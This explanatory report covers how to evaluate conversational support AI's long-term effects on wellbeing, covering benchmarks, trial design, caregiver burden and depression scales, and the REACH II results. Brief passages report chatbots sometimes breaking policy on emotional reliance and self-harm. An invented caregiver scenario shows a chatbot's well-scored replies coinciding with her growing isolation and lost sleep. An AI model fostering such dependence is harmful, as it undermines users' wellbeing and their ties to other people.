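# Evaluating the long-term wellbeing effects of conversational support AI

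## Why is a safe response not enough to show that support AI helps?

Support AI is any conversational AI that people use for emotional support, personal advice or company, whether or not it was built for that. The term covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps and mental health chatbots. Developers check these systems mainly with response-level tests, which grade individual replies or conversations. Researchers interested in long-term wellbeing instead study whether someone who has talked to the system for months is better off than they would have been without it.

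Suppose a 70-year-old woman looks after her husband, who has dementia. She is a family caregiver, an unpaid relative or friend who looks after someone ill or disabled. Most nights, once he is asleep, she tells a chatbot about the day: he hid his hearing aids again, she shouted at him, she feels ashamed. To find out whether the chatbot is good for her, an evaluator could judge a single reply or the whole of tonight's conversation, or could check in a year how she sleeps, whether she is depressed and who else she talks to. Most safety testing stops at the reply or the conversation. The effects over a year matter most to her, but they are much harder to judge.

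### How many people use AI this way

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional or mental health support range from a few per cent to nearly half, depending on whom the surveyors ask and what they count as support. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reported that 29.3% of 584 AI users in Israel had turned to AI at least once for emotional support or help with coping, as had 47% of those in severe distress. Gawel (2026) noted in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that the study appeared in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used a chatbot for mental health support, with much higher use among vulnerable young people.

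Estimates are higher when the question is broader. In a US survey by the Washington Post and Elon University, 27% of respondents took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots, and half of those said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. According to Kim Da-woon (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults and then drew a sample of 1,000 regular AI users, so the 27% may describe AI users rather than all adults. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, reports that life advice makes up about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, based on an internal document that an OpenAI employee passed to the New York Times. Nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. Because the 15% is a share of conversations rather than users, a few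 heavy users could account for much of it.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that people valued an AI listener that is always available, keeps them anonymous, does not judge and places no burden on anyone. Reddit posters may not resemble other users, but a caregiver who has already rung her sister twice this week might well value the same things.

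### How a response-level test works

A tester writes a prompt or takes one from real use, such as "I shouted at him again tonight. I'm a terrible wife." The model under test replies, and a grader compares the reply with a rubric, a list of features that experts think a good reply should have or avoid, each worth some points. The grader can be a person, but for thousands of replies it is usually another AI model. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, averaged over all prompts.

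A made-up rubric for this prompt might give 4 points for acknowledging her exhaustion without blame, 3 for inviting her to say more, and 3 for pointing her towards people who could help. It might take away 2 for a curt tone. A comforting reply that meets the first two criteria but mentions nobody else scores 7 out of 10.

HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health answers, also scores replies against rubrics, and this scoring needs care. Long answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, so OpenAI corrects for length. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' use, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in September, Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 points before the correction and 64.7 after it. On the original HealthBench, Astra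 scored 58.3 and its predecessor scored 57.0. OpenAI thinks strong models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on that test, roughly the level at which the remaining differences reflect unreliable measurement more than better answers.

The tests also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists a new MentalHealthBench beside HealthBench, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because policies, graders and datasets change between them. So system cards don't reliably show how replies have changed over the years, let alone how users have changed.

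### Simulated users and company statistics

Testing with a single prompt misses problems that develop over a long conversation, so testers increasingly have an AI model play the user. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, whose first version covers suicide risk. One model talks with the chatbot under test while playing a persona developed under clinical guidance, with its own risk factors, background and readiness to disclose. Another model judges the conversation against a clinical rubric, and the judgements are combined into a rating of the chatbot.

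*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) evaluates the VERA-MH instrument itself. It tests whether experienced clinicians agree with one another when they use the rubric, whether the AI judge agrees with the clinicians, whether different judge models give the same ratings, and how realistic the simulated users are. Good results on all four would make VERA-MH a sound measure of conversations, but they would not show what happens to people after the conversations end.

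OpenAI runs simulated-user tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, its term for unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with company policy. OpenAI's August card *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on emotional reliance, so about one message in 26 broke the policy. The average doesn't show how those messages are spread across conversations. A model that slips once in every 25-message conversation gets the same score as one that behaves perfectly in 24 such conversations and badly throughout the 25th, but the user in that 25th conversation has a very different experience.

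Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate change over time by pairing AI therapists with simulated patients whose thoughts and feelings shift in response to the therapist. Their test case was alcohol use disorder. They argue that current benchmarks often miss risks that develop over a course of therapy, and their method can expose bad patterns of care across sessions. But whether a simulated patient gets better or worse depends on the designers' model of how drinkers behave, which can only be tested with data from real patients.

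Companies also have data on real users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people. OpenAI distinguishes these live measurements, which track how common a problem is in ordinary use, from its prepared tests, which are closer to a "worst case". But the weekly figure would be the same whether one million people stayed attached all year or a different million went through a difficult period each week, and those are very different problems. The figure also depends on what people type, so it can miss a user who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it.

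### What the tests do well

Response-level tests are still needed. A developer can run them overnight on every new version before release. In OpenAI's first published test of emotional reliance, in October 2025, the compliance score rose from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. Such a clear difference makes the test useful to the people who have to fix the older version.

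Tests with simulated users can also examine dangers that are hard to study in trials. No ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that they expect to reply dangerously, and a trial with 400 participants would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Simulations put nobody at risk, and testers can repeat a rare case as often as they like. By May 2026, the leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide in tests by the company Mpathic, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). They still did worse when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly over a long conversation.

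Good tests can also disagree with live use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm in the simulated conversations, a statistically significant drop from 0.967 for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model on real traffic, and said it would investigate the disparity. Both measurements concern replies, and they are even further from measuring a user's wellbeing a year later than they are from each other.

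### What happens outside the conversation

The effects of support AI accumulate over repeated use. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave an emotional support companion called PAIR to 19 people for 14 days and recorded 1,093 sessions, about four a day per person. Participants found that the system did not retain some corrections and repeated advice. A grader who sees only one session cannot notice either problem. Two weeks is also short compared with the years that dementia can last.

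On the first night, a suggestion to ring a carers' helpline gives the caregiver new information. By the sixtieth night, the caregiver is used to the suggestion and skips over it, though its wording and safety score are the same. The comfort may wear off as well, since first impressions tend to overstate a chatbot's lasting appeal.

A transcript also doesn't show what the user has stopped doing, such as phone calls she no longer makes. Kim reported that when a Korean recruitment company asked 1,110 young job seekers whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% named friends, 26% generative AI and 18% family. That could mean AI has replaced parents, or that people are telling it worries they previously told no one. The research Sandle described suggests that AI supplements other help for teenagers in England. To find out whether AI replaces or adds to other support for any group, researchers would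 need to know whom its members would have talked to otherwise.

The largest gap is that a safe response doesn't show whether people are better off than they would have been without the AI. In the PAIR study, people felt more positive after guided conversations than before them. But people tend to open a support app when they feel bad, and bad moods often lift within the hour with or without an app. Over a year, a before-and-after comparison can instead understate the benefit. A caregiver whose burden stays level while her husband declines may look as if she has gained nothing, when she would have got much worse without help.

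Suppose that from January our caregiver talks to the chatbot for ten minutes a night. Every reply acknowledges her exhaustion, invites her to say more and suggests that she ask her family for help, so it scores 10 out of 10 on the made-up rubric. By April she has stopped ringing her sister on Sundays, because she has already talked everything through with the chatbot. Her sister hears less about how bad things are and no longer offers to sit with the caregiver's husband on Saturdays. By August the caregiver is talking to the chatbot for ninety minutes a night, when she would otherwise be asleep. In November she catches pneumonia, and nobody else in the family knows what medication her husband takes. A grader could read all 300 conversations and still find nothing to mark down.

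Now suppose that in February, on the fifth night she asks whether she is a bad wife, the chatbot replies that she has asked this all week, another talk tonight probably won't help, and she should ring the memory clinic in the morning about day care. The reply scores 1 out of 10, with 3 points for directing her to help and 2 taken off for its tone. She is offended and closes the app. The next day, still cross, she calls the clinic. By March her husband spends two days a week at a day centre while she sleeps and sees people.

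Both stories are invented, and they could easily be rewritten to suggest the opposite. The blunt reply might have convinced her that nobody wants to listen, and the sister might have drifted away for reasons of her own. A reader of the transcripts cannot tell which version is true. To find out, researchers have to follow real people and compare them with similar people who did not have the chatbot.

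### The vocabulary of trials

Comparing people who use support AI with people who don't is a poor way to tell whether it helps, because the two groups may differ from the start. In the Israeli survey, the most distressed people were the most likely to have used AI for support, so users could look worse off than non-users even if the chatbot had helped every one of them. This problem is called confounding, which means that another factor, here the earlier distress, affects both who uses the tool and how they fare. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

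Randomisation gives researchers a fair comparison. If a computer picks 200 of 400 caregivers at random to receive a chatbot, the other 200 are the control group, and their outcomes show what would have happened without it. Because chance alone decides who gets the chatbot, the groups start out alike on average in distress, money, help from family and everything else, including things nobody measured.

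After a year, everyone fills in a questionnaire about the burden of caring, on which higher scores mean a heavier burden. The chatbot group averages 38 and the control group 41. Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how much caregivers' scores vary. If the usual spread of scores, the standard deviation (SD), is 15 points, the effect size is 3 divided by 15, or 0.2 SD. Expressing effects in SDs lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires.

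A trial of 400 different caregivers would have given a slightly different result. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The usual method gives a range that contains the true effect in about 95 of every 100 trials. Here the range is about 0.1 to 5.9 points, so the chatbot probably helps, but perhaps only very slightly. With 50 people in each group instead of 200, the same 3-point difference would have a range from about 9 points better to 3 points worse, so the trial could not rule out harm.

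Suppose next that 80 of the 200 caregivers given the chatbot stop using it within a month. An intention-to-treat analysis still compares all 200, including those who never opened the app, with all 200 in the control group. It estimates the effect of offering the tool, which is what a health service or an employer would need to know. Comparing only the 120 who kept using it with the control group could bias the result, because those 120 selected themselves. They may have had more energy to begin with, or been lonelier. The control group also includes people who would have quit, but nobody can identify them and leave them out.

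Follow-up, the period over which researchers keep measuring, has usually been short in trials of support AI. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many trials) in which most of the 32 randomised trials reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks. The longer follow-up lasts, the more people drop out before the final measurement. This loss, called attrition, can make people seem to improve when they haven't. Suppose 200 caregivers start with an average burden of 40 and none of them changes all year. If the 50 most overwhelmed, who average 55, drop out, the remaining 150 average 35, so burden seems to have fallen by 5 points. Even a randomised comparison can mislead when more people leave one group than the other, or leave for different reasons.

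### Why caregiver trials are a useful model

Researchers have run randomised trials of support for family caregivers since the 1980s. The strain of caregiving lasts for years and usually gets heavier, so a brief lift in mood would not be enough. Much of the support they test is talk, including counselling, telephone calls, support groups and advice on difficult behaviour. Some teams followed caregivers for years, through a husband's move to a nursing home and after his death. Researchers had to decide what to measure, what to compare the support with and how much of it to give. The gains they found were often modest, which is a reason not to expect too much from a chatbot.

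The comparison with caregiver counselling has limits. Most people who use support AI are not caregivers, and a 19-year-old who worries about exams may well feel better by summer even without help. A counselling programme has set hours and usually an end date, whereas people can use a chatbot whenever and for as long as they like. Dependence, which was hardly a concern with six counselling sessions, therefore becomes a pressing one. Counsellors in many caregiver programmes also worked to involve relatives, whereas a caregiver can end up telling a chatbot everything she used to tell her family.

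The product also changes during a trial. OpenAI updated or replaced ChatGPT's everyday model in May, June and August 2026, as the comparisons in its August card show, so a caregiver who joined a trial that April would have talked to four versions by the autumn. It is also hard to keep the control group from using a chatbot. Caregivers in the control group of a counselling trial could rarely arrange the same programme for themselves, but anyone in the control group of a chatbot trial can open a similar chatbot on their phone the same evening.

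## Which measurements show whether a person is better off?

A control group shows what would have happened without a chatbot, but only for the outcomes that researchers measure. Trials of caregiver support usually measure burden and depression, and some add anxiety, loneliness or quality of life. The choice of scale matters because the same year of chatbot use can look good on one and bad on another.

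### The Zarit Burden Interview

Caregiver burden is the harm that caregivers think caring for someone does to their health, emotions, finances and social life. The usual measure is the Zarit Burden Interview, which the psychologist Steven Zarit and two colleagues published in 1980 for people looking after relatives with dementia. Researchers now also use it with caregivers of people with stroke, cancer or chronic mental illness, according to *New COA website*, an announcement by Mapi Research Trust, which licenses the scale. The first version had 29 questions, as *Assessment of Burden Among Family Caregivers of Schizophrenia* reports, and the standard one has 22.

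For 21 of the questions, the caregiver rates how often she feels a certain way, from 0 (never) to 4 (nearly always). For the last question, she rates how burdened she feels overall, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The total score ranges from 0 to 88.

Suppose the caregiver who talks to a chatbot each night fills in the questionnaire before she starts and again six months later:

| Question (shortened) | Baseline | Six months |
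|---|---|---|
| Angry around your relative | 3 | 1 |
| Strained around your relative | 3 | 2 |
| Uncertain what to do about your relative | 3 | 2 |
| Should be doing more | 3 | 1 |
| Could do a better job | 3 | 1 |
| Not enough time for yourself | 3 | 4 |
| Health has suffered | 2 | 3 |
| Unable to go on caring much longer | 1 | 2 |
| The other 14 questions together | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | **45** | **40** |

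The carer's total score has fallen by 5 points because she feels less angry and guilty, even though she has less time to herself, feels less healthy and is less sure she can carry on. Her answer about her social life hasn't changed. The question is about whether caring has harmed her social life, so she has no reason to answer it differently if she has drifted away from her sister because she now confides in the chatbot.

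Researchers are safer comparing scores than the labels attached to them, because the labels are unreliable. On the *Burden Interview* form hosted by the British brain injury charity Headway, 41 to 60 is "moderate to severe burden" and 21 to 40 is "mild to moderate", so she has moved down a band. But these bands rest on preliminary findings, according to the form. Under the Spanish bands in *Relation among Caregivers' Burden, Abuse and Behavioural Disorder in People with Dementia*, any score below 46 means no burden, so she had none to begin with. RehabMeasures, an online guide to clinical scales, lists a cut-off of 24 to 26 for further assessment, based on Japanese caregivers of people with stroke or lung disease.

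Many studies use shorter versions of the Zarit Burden Interview. One with 12 questions has a maximum score of 48, and *Psychometric Evaluation and Workflow Integration Study of a Tablet-Based Tool* counts 17 or more as high burden. A four-question screen has a maximum of 16, and the *Zarit Burden Interview* scoring sheet counts 8 or more as high. Bédard, Molloy and colleagues (2001) found correlations with the full scale of 0.92 to 0.97 for their short version and 0.83 to 0.93 for their screen. Even with correlations this high, a short form can rank caregivers well on one day but detect change poorly. Our caregiver's score would fall only from 11 to 10 on the screen, which has no questions about anger or guilt and would miss most of her improvement.

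Subscores can also be hard to compare across studies. Hébert, Bravo and Préville (2000), in *Reliability, Validity and Reference Values of the Zarit Burden Interview*, proposed a 12-question version with 3 questions on "personal strain" and 9 on "role strain". *Caregiver Burden in a Home-Based Primary Care Population* (2026) instead has 10 questions on personal strain and 2 on role strain. Two trials that both report a fall in personal strain could therefore have measured quite different things.

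### Depression and anxiety

Scales of depression and anxiety are not specific to caregivers, so researchers can use them with almost any adult who talks to support AI. These are the ones that appear most often in caregiver and chatbot trials:

| Scale | Questions and range | Common cut-off | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | 9 on depression, 0–27 | 10 | Anxiety; whether poor sleep comes from depression or from a husband who wanders at night |
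| Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) | 7 on anxiety, 0–21 | 10 | Low mood |
| Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D) | 20 on depression, 0–60 | 16 | Anything before the past week |
| Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS) | 7 on each, 0–21 for each | 8 or 9 | Sleep problems and suicidal thoughts |
| Geriatric Depression Scale, short form | 15 yes-or-no questions, 0–15 | 5 or 6 | How often or how badly each symptom occurs |

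Someone who scores at or above the cut-off counts as a case, which means that a clinical disorder is likely but not diagnosed. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people that compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews. Where the interviews were semi-structured, a cut-off of 10 correctly identified 88% of people with major depression and 86% of people without it. If 200 of 1,000 caregivers were depressed, the cut-off would flag 176 of them and 112 of the others, so nearly four in ten cases would be false alarms.

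Counting cases also discards information about how much each person's score changed. A caregiver whose PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9 stops being a case, while one whose score falls from 22 to 11 is still a case, though her life has probably changed far more. A trial can report the count beside the average score, because the count helps health services estimate how many people may need treatment.

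### Burden and mood can move separately

Heavily burdened caregivers tend to be more depressed, but the link is only moderate. Among 312 Canadian caregivers, Hébert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between burden and depressive mood, so burden accounted for only about a third of the variation in depressive mood.

Caregivers' sense of burden can fall much more than their depression when a relative enters a nursing home. Gaugler, Mittelman and colleagues (2010), in *Clinically significant changes in burden and depression among dementia caregivers*, followed 1,116 American caregivers for a year after a relative with dementia moved into a home. The share with high burden fell from 52.9% to 16.7%, but the share with likely depression fell only from 36.2% to 27.2%. A nursing home takes over the washing and lifting, but many caregivers may still grieve or feel guilty. The researchers had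 no accepted cut-off for high burden, so they chose the score that best separated depressed caregivers from the rest. That choice should have made the two measures move together, which makes the gap more striking.

A trial of problem-solving training found the same thing in individual caregivers. *Problem-solving training to improve caregiver burden and depressive symptoms among dementia caregivers* (Juengst, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared 91 caregivers' scores before the training and six months later. By the researchers' thresholds, 28 improved only on burden, 4 only on depression, 23 on both and 36 on neither. More caregivers improved on burden than on depression partly because all 91 had screened positive for burden at the start but only 27 for depression, so many had little room to improve on depression.

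A comforting chatbot could therefore lift a caregiver's mood while she still gets up four times a night, and one that fills in the day-care forms could save her hours without making her any less sad about her husband. Neither type of scale measures the work of caregiving, so researchers have to count hours of care separately. In the nursing home study, caregivers provided about 75 hours of care in a typical week before the move.

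### How much change would people notice?

The minimal clinically important difference is the smallest change on a scale that people notice as an improvement or a worsening. To find it, researchers measure people twice and ask them whether they feel better, the same or worse. *How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) reports on a study that did this with 400 patients of British family doctors, at four interviews two weeks apart. Among patients with moderate symptoms who felt better, scores fell by an average of 21% on the PHQ-9 and 27% on the GAD-7. Patients became more likely to report feeling better than feeling the same at a drop of 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 1.5 on the GAD-7.

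Other methods give different thresholds. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, used data from two depression trials to find the change at which a patient had a 50% chance of feeling better. This averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it depended heavily on how severe people's symptoms were at the start, ranging from no change for those with almost no symptoms to 14 PHQ-9 points for the most severely depressed. Talking-therapy services in England use a threshold of 6 points on the PHQ-9, based on the scale's reliability.

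Researchers have not agreed on how much a patient's score must improve to count as enough. *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a 2026 study, uses 5 points, while *Effect of depression screening on future depressive symptoms*, from the same year, uses a 21% reduction. A patient whose score falls from 15 to 11 meets the second threshold but not the first. A team that doesn't commit to a threshold before seeing its data can pick the one that makes its product look better.

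These thresholds are especially important in large trials, and researchers can cheaply recruit thousands of people through a popular app. Suppose 2,000 people get a chatbot and 2,000 don't. After six months, the chatbot group averages 0.6 points lower on the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5. The confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but if every user improved by 0.6 points, hardly any of them would notice.

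The mean gain would also be 0.6 points if 300 of the 2,000 users gained 4 points and the other 1,700 gained nothing, in which case the chatbot would have made a real difference to 15% of them. A worse possibility, with the same mean, is that 500 users gained 4 points, 200 lost 4 points and the rest didn't change. To distinguish these cases, researchers can report how many people in each group improved by an important amount and how many worsened by as much. The control group is essential here too. If 30% of chatbot users and 20% of the control group improve that much, the chatbot accounts for the improvement in about 10 of every 100 users.

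Nobody has established how large a change on the Zarit scale must be for caregivers to notice it. Ballesteros, Santos and colleagues, in *Unidimensional 12 Item Zarit Caregiver Burden Interview*, listed this among the work still to do on their short version. Juengst and colleagues counted any fall of 1 point or more on the full scale as clinically important, because 1 point was the standard error of the mean in their sample. This is a poor basis because the standard error of the mean describes how precisely a study has estimated an average, and it shrinks as more people take part, regardless of how they feel. Scores in the trial fell by 3.0 points on average, and the changes had an SD of 9.2. In the trial, 56% of caregivers improved by at least a point, but with a spread that wide, nearly half would have done so even if the average had not changed.

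So it is hard to say whether our caregiver's 5 points matter. Researchers running a trial could find out by asking her at six months whether caring feels easier, harder or about the same.

### Loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing

The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how alone people feel. It has 20 questions, and scores range from 20 to 80. *Combined effects of loneliness and inflammation on depression in people with HIV* points out that none of the questions contains the word "lonely", and it treats a score of 44 or more as high loneliness. However, *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms* notes that the scale has no clinical cut-off. A three-question version, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, is short enough to repeat every month. But a chatbot might supply a feeling of companionship, so the score could improve in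 someone who is seeing fewer people.

The six-question *Lubben Social Network Scale* measures actual social ties. People count the relatives and friends they see or hear from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Scores run from 0 to 30, and a score below 12 suggests a high risk of isolation. The counts are coarse, so a caregiver who used to ring her sister every Sunday and now rings once a month can give the same answer about contact. Researchers would need a diary of calls and visits to detect that change.

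For general wellbeing, many studies use the WHO-5, a five-statement questionnaire that the WHO (2024) now publishes for free use. People rate how much of the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how much of that time their days have been full of things that interest them. Each answer scores 0 to 5, and the sum is multiplied by 4 to give a total out of 100. A total below 50 is a reason to check for a condition such as depression. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being* puts a clinically relevant change at 10 points. Each step on an answer is worth 4 points, so a person's answers have to rise by at least three steps in total to show a clinically relevant improvement.

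The WHO-5 can detect some harms of support AI that a burden scale would miss. If late-night conversations leave the caregiver tired, her score on the question about waking up rested should drop. But the WHO-5 shows little about whether she finds her life worthwhile. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules*, a guide for national statistics offices, treats people's evaluation of their lives and their sense of meaning as separate from their feelings. None of these scales measures dependence on a chatbot, so separate instruments are needed for that.

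### Why answers can mislead

Participants know whether they have been talking to a chatbot for six months, so a trial can't hide this from them as a drug trial can with a dummy pill. People who received the app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly, while people who hoped for it and didn't get it may answer more negatively. If this biased PHQ-9 scores by one point, the bias would exceed the 0.6-point effect in the example above. Using interviewers who don't know who received the app helps only a little, because the answers still come from the participants. Giving the control group another plausible app helps more, as do measures that depend less on opinion, such as sleep-tracker data and day-care attendance records.

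Healthy participants cause a different problem, called a floor effect, because they have little room to improve. Hébert and colleagues found much lower burden in a representative sample of caregivers than earlier studies had found in caregivers who were easy to recruit. The average score in the representative sample was 22.4 and the median was 18.5, so more than half the caregivers scored in the form's "little or no burden" band. A company that recruits from all its users would probably have the same problem. Someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 2 can improve by at most 2 points but can get worse by 25. A trial made up mostly of such people could miss a real benefit to distressed users, though it could still detect harm.

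The standards people use to rate themselves also shift. In a 1986 study by Zarit and colleagues, summarised by RehabMeasures, the husbands and wives who were still caring for their spouses at home after two years scored 29.2 on burden, down from 33.6. Yet they reported memory and behaviour problems in their spouses almost as often as before. They may have learned to cope, or they may have come to see as normal what had once seemed unbearable, and their burden scores would fall in either case. Randomisation deals with this only if standards shift equally in both groups. A chatbot might shift them only among the people who use it, for example by assuring a caregiver every night that anyone would lose their temper, which could change what she counts as anger.

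Companies have far more data on satisfaction and engagement than from any of these scales, but neither is a good measure of benefit. A person can enjoy a conversation every night and be no better off after a year. Usage is also ambiguous. People may talk to a chatbot more because it helps or because their lives are getting worse, and they may stop because they have recovered or because they have given up on it. When the caregiver in the earlier example went from ten minutes a night to ninety, an engagement dashboard would have shown a ninefold improvement. Minutes of use are better treated as the dose of support a person receives, and researchers still have to measure its effects.

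Engagement can also distort results from good scales. *Improving Well-being With a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool* reports WHO-5 scores for users of an AI wellbeing service who completed the questionnaire at least twice. The results therefore exclude anyone who disliked the service and left after the first questionnaire.

### Measuring burden in people who are not caregivers

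Most people who use support AI can't fill in the Zarit scale, because almost every question mentions "your relative". For a student worried about exams, a researcher could replace "your relative" with "your problems", but that would create a new, untested questionnaire.

Even moving the scale from one group of caregivers to another requires new testing. Kühnel, Ramsenthaler and colleagues tested two short versions for use in palliative care in *Validation of two short versions of the Zarit Burden Interview* (2020). They examined whether caregivers found the questions relevant and acceptable, whether the answers fitted together statistically, whether different raters agreed, and whether scores differed between groups that ought to differ.

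A burden scale for general users would have to begin with interviews about what weighs on them. It would then need most of the properties that *Measurement Properties of Caregiver Impact Measures in Pediatric Chronic Gastrointestinal Disorders* lists from COSMIN, an international set of standards for health questionnaires. One is measurement invariance, which here would mean that an equally burdened student and pensioner get the same score. Scores would also have to stay steady when nothing in a person's life has changed and move when something has. A long-term trial depends on this last property, called responsiveness, but even established scales can lack evidence of it. *Measuring carer quality of life in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, a review of questionnaires for carers of people with that muscle-wasting disease, found no evidence on the Zarit scale's responsiveness in this group. For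 now, scales of depression, loneliness and wellbeing are the safer choice for users who are not caregivers.

### The person being cared for

If a trial measures only how caregivers are doing, a result that harms their spouses can look like a success. In the study by Gaugler and colleagues, caregivers' burden fell steeply after the person they cared for entered a nursing home. If a chatbot led caregivers to choose a nursing home a year earlier, their burden scores would probably improve, whether or not the move was good for their spouses.

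Researchers can record some outcomes for the person cared for without relying on anyone's judgement, such as falls, hospital stays and the date of a move into a care home. Agitation and distress are harder to measure objectively. On the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, a common scale for people with dementia, the caregiver usually rates how often each symptom occurs and how severe it is. A caregiver who feels calmer may therefore rate her husband as calmer even if he hasn't changed. Many people in the earlier stages of dementia can describe their own quality of life. Later on, a nurse or day-centre worker who doesn't know which study group the family is in can rate it.

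## What have trials of support for family caregivers found?

By 2016, researchers had run more than 200 randomised trials of programmes that combine several kinds of help for dementia caregivers (Graham-Phillips, Roth and colleagues, *Differences by Race/Ethnicity in the Delivery of the Resources for Enhancing Alzheimer's*, 2016). Four trials, two American and two British, show that the results depend on the kind of help. In REACH II, the NYU Caregiver Intervention and START, trained staff taught caregivers to handle specific problems or counselled them together with their families, and the caregivers were less depressed afterwards than a control group. In BECCA, volunteers kept caregivers company and listened to them, which is closer to how many people use a chatbot, and the caregivers were no better off than a control group.

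### REACH II: skills training at home

REACH (Resources for Enhancing Alzheimer's Caregiver Health) is a research programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In its first phase, REACH I, researchers tested different kinds of help at six sites with 1,222 caregivers and the relatives they looked after. Burden fell more when caregivers practised skills and rehearsed difficult situations in role play than when they only received educational materials, according to *Impact of a Community Based Implementation of REACH II Program for Caregivers*. A pooled analysis of the sites, summarised by Stanford Health Care, found that the programmes reduced burden overall, but only Miami's combination of family therapy and computer technology had a significant effect on depressive symptoms.

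The researchers used these findings to design a single programme, which they tested in five US cities. *Enhancing the quality of life of dementia caregivers* (2006) reports the results for 642 caregivers, of whom 212 were Hispanic, 219 white and 211 Black. People were eligible if they had looked after a relative with dementia for at least four hours a day over the previous six months and felt some distress about it. About half were offered nine 90-minute home visits and three 30-minute phone calls, 15 hours in all over six months. They could also join support groups by phone.

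The staff needed a bachelor's degree and training in the programme. They first worked out which problems troubled each caregiver most, then spent more time on those. A woman whose husband kept trying to leave the house at night might practise ways of distracting him, while one who had stopped going to her own doctor might plan how to get to an appointment. The control group received a packet of leaflets about dementia and two brief phone calls to ask how they were.

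The main outcome was a quality-of-life measure with five parts: depression, burden, self-care, social support and the relative's problem behaviours. NIH's *Novel Program Enhances Dementia Caregivers' Quality of Life* (2006) reports how many people had a large, clinically important improvement after six months:

| Caregivers | Programme | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 45% | 7% | 38 points |
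| White | 40% | 13% | 27 points |
| African American | 28% | 11% | 17 points |

At six months, 12.6% of the programme group had likely clinical depression, compared with 22.7% of the control group. That is about one fewer case for every ten caregivers offered the programme. According to PsychiatryOnline, the researchers measured depression with the CES-D, a questionnaire that can identify likely cases but can't diagnose them.

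The programme seems to have helped different groups in different ways. Hispanic caregivers improved most on depression and their relatives' behaviour, white caregivers on social support, and African American spouses on burden and self-care. These group results are less certain than the overall result because three groups and five outcomes make 15 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if the programme had no effect.

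Among African American caregivers, the improvement in quality of life was clear only for husbands and wives. Graham-Phillips and colleagues later found that African American caregivers had also received less of the programme, an average of 683 minutes, compared with 798 for white and 842 for Hispanic caregivers. Differences in age, education, employment and relationship to the patient didn't account for the gap. Less time in the programme might explain the weaker results, but people may also skip sessions that aren't helping them. The researchers suggested that a programme focused on distress may have appealed less to African American caregivers, who reported less distress in some earlier studies.

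A similar pattern appeared when a Texas charity offered the programme as a regular service. *Community-Based Implementation of a Caregiver Education Program, REACH-TX* (Cho, Smith and Stevens, 2019) compared 1,495 caregivers' scores before the programme and six months later. White and Hispanic caregivers improved significantly on burden, depression and social support, but African American caregivers did not. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the programme.

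REACH II's main weakness is that the researchers measured the outcomes only once, just as the six months of visits ended, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefits lasted. Many people in the control group also told the researchers that taking part had helped them "some" or "a great deal", though they had received only leaflets and two phone calls. NIH took this as a sign that even minimal attention can help, which may be right. But it also shows that satisfaction surveys are weak evidence of whether one kind of support works better than another, since a survey of this control group alone could have made two phone calls look like a successful treatment.

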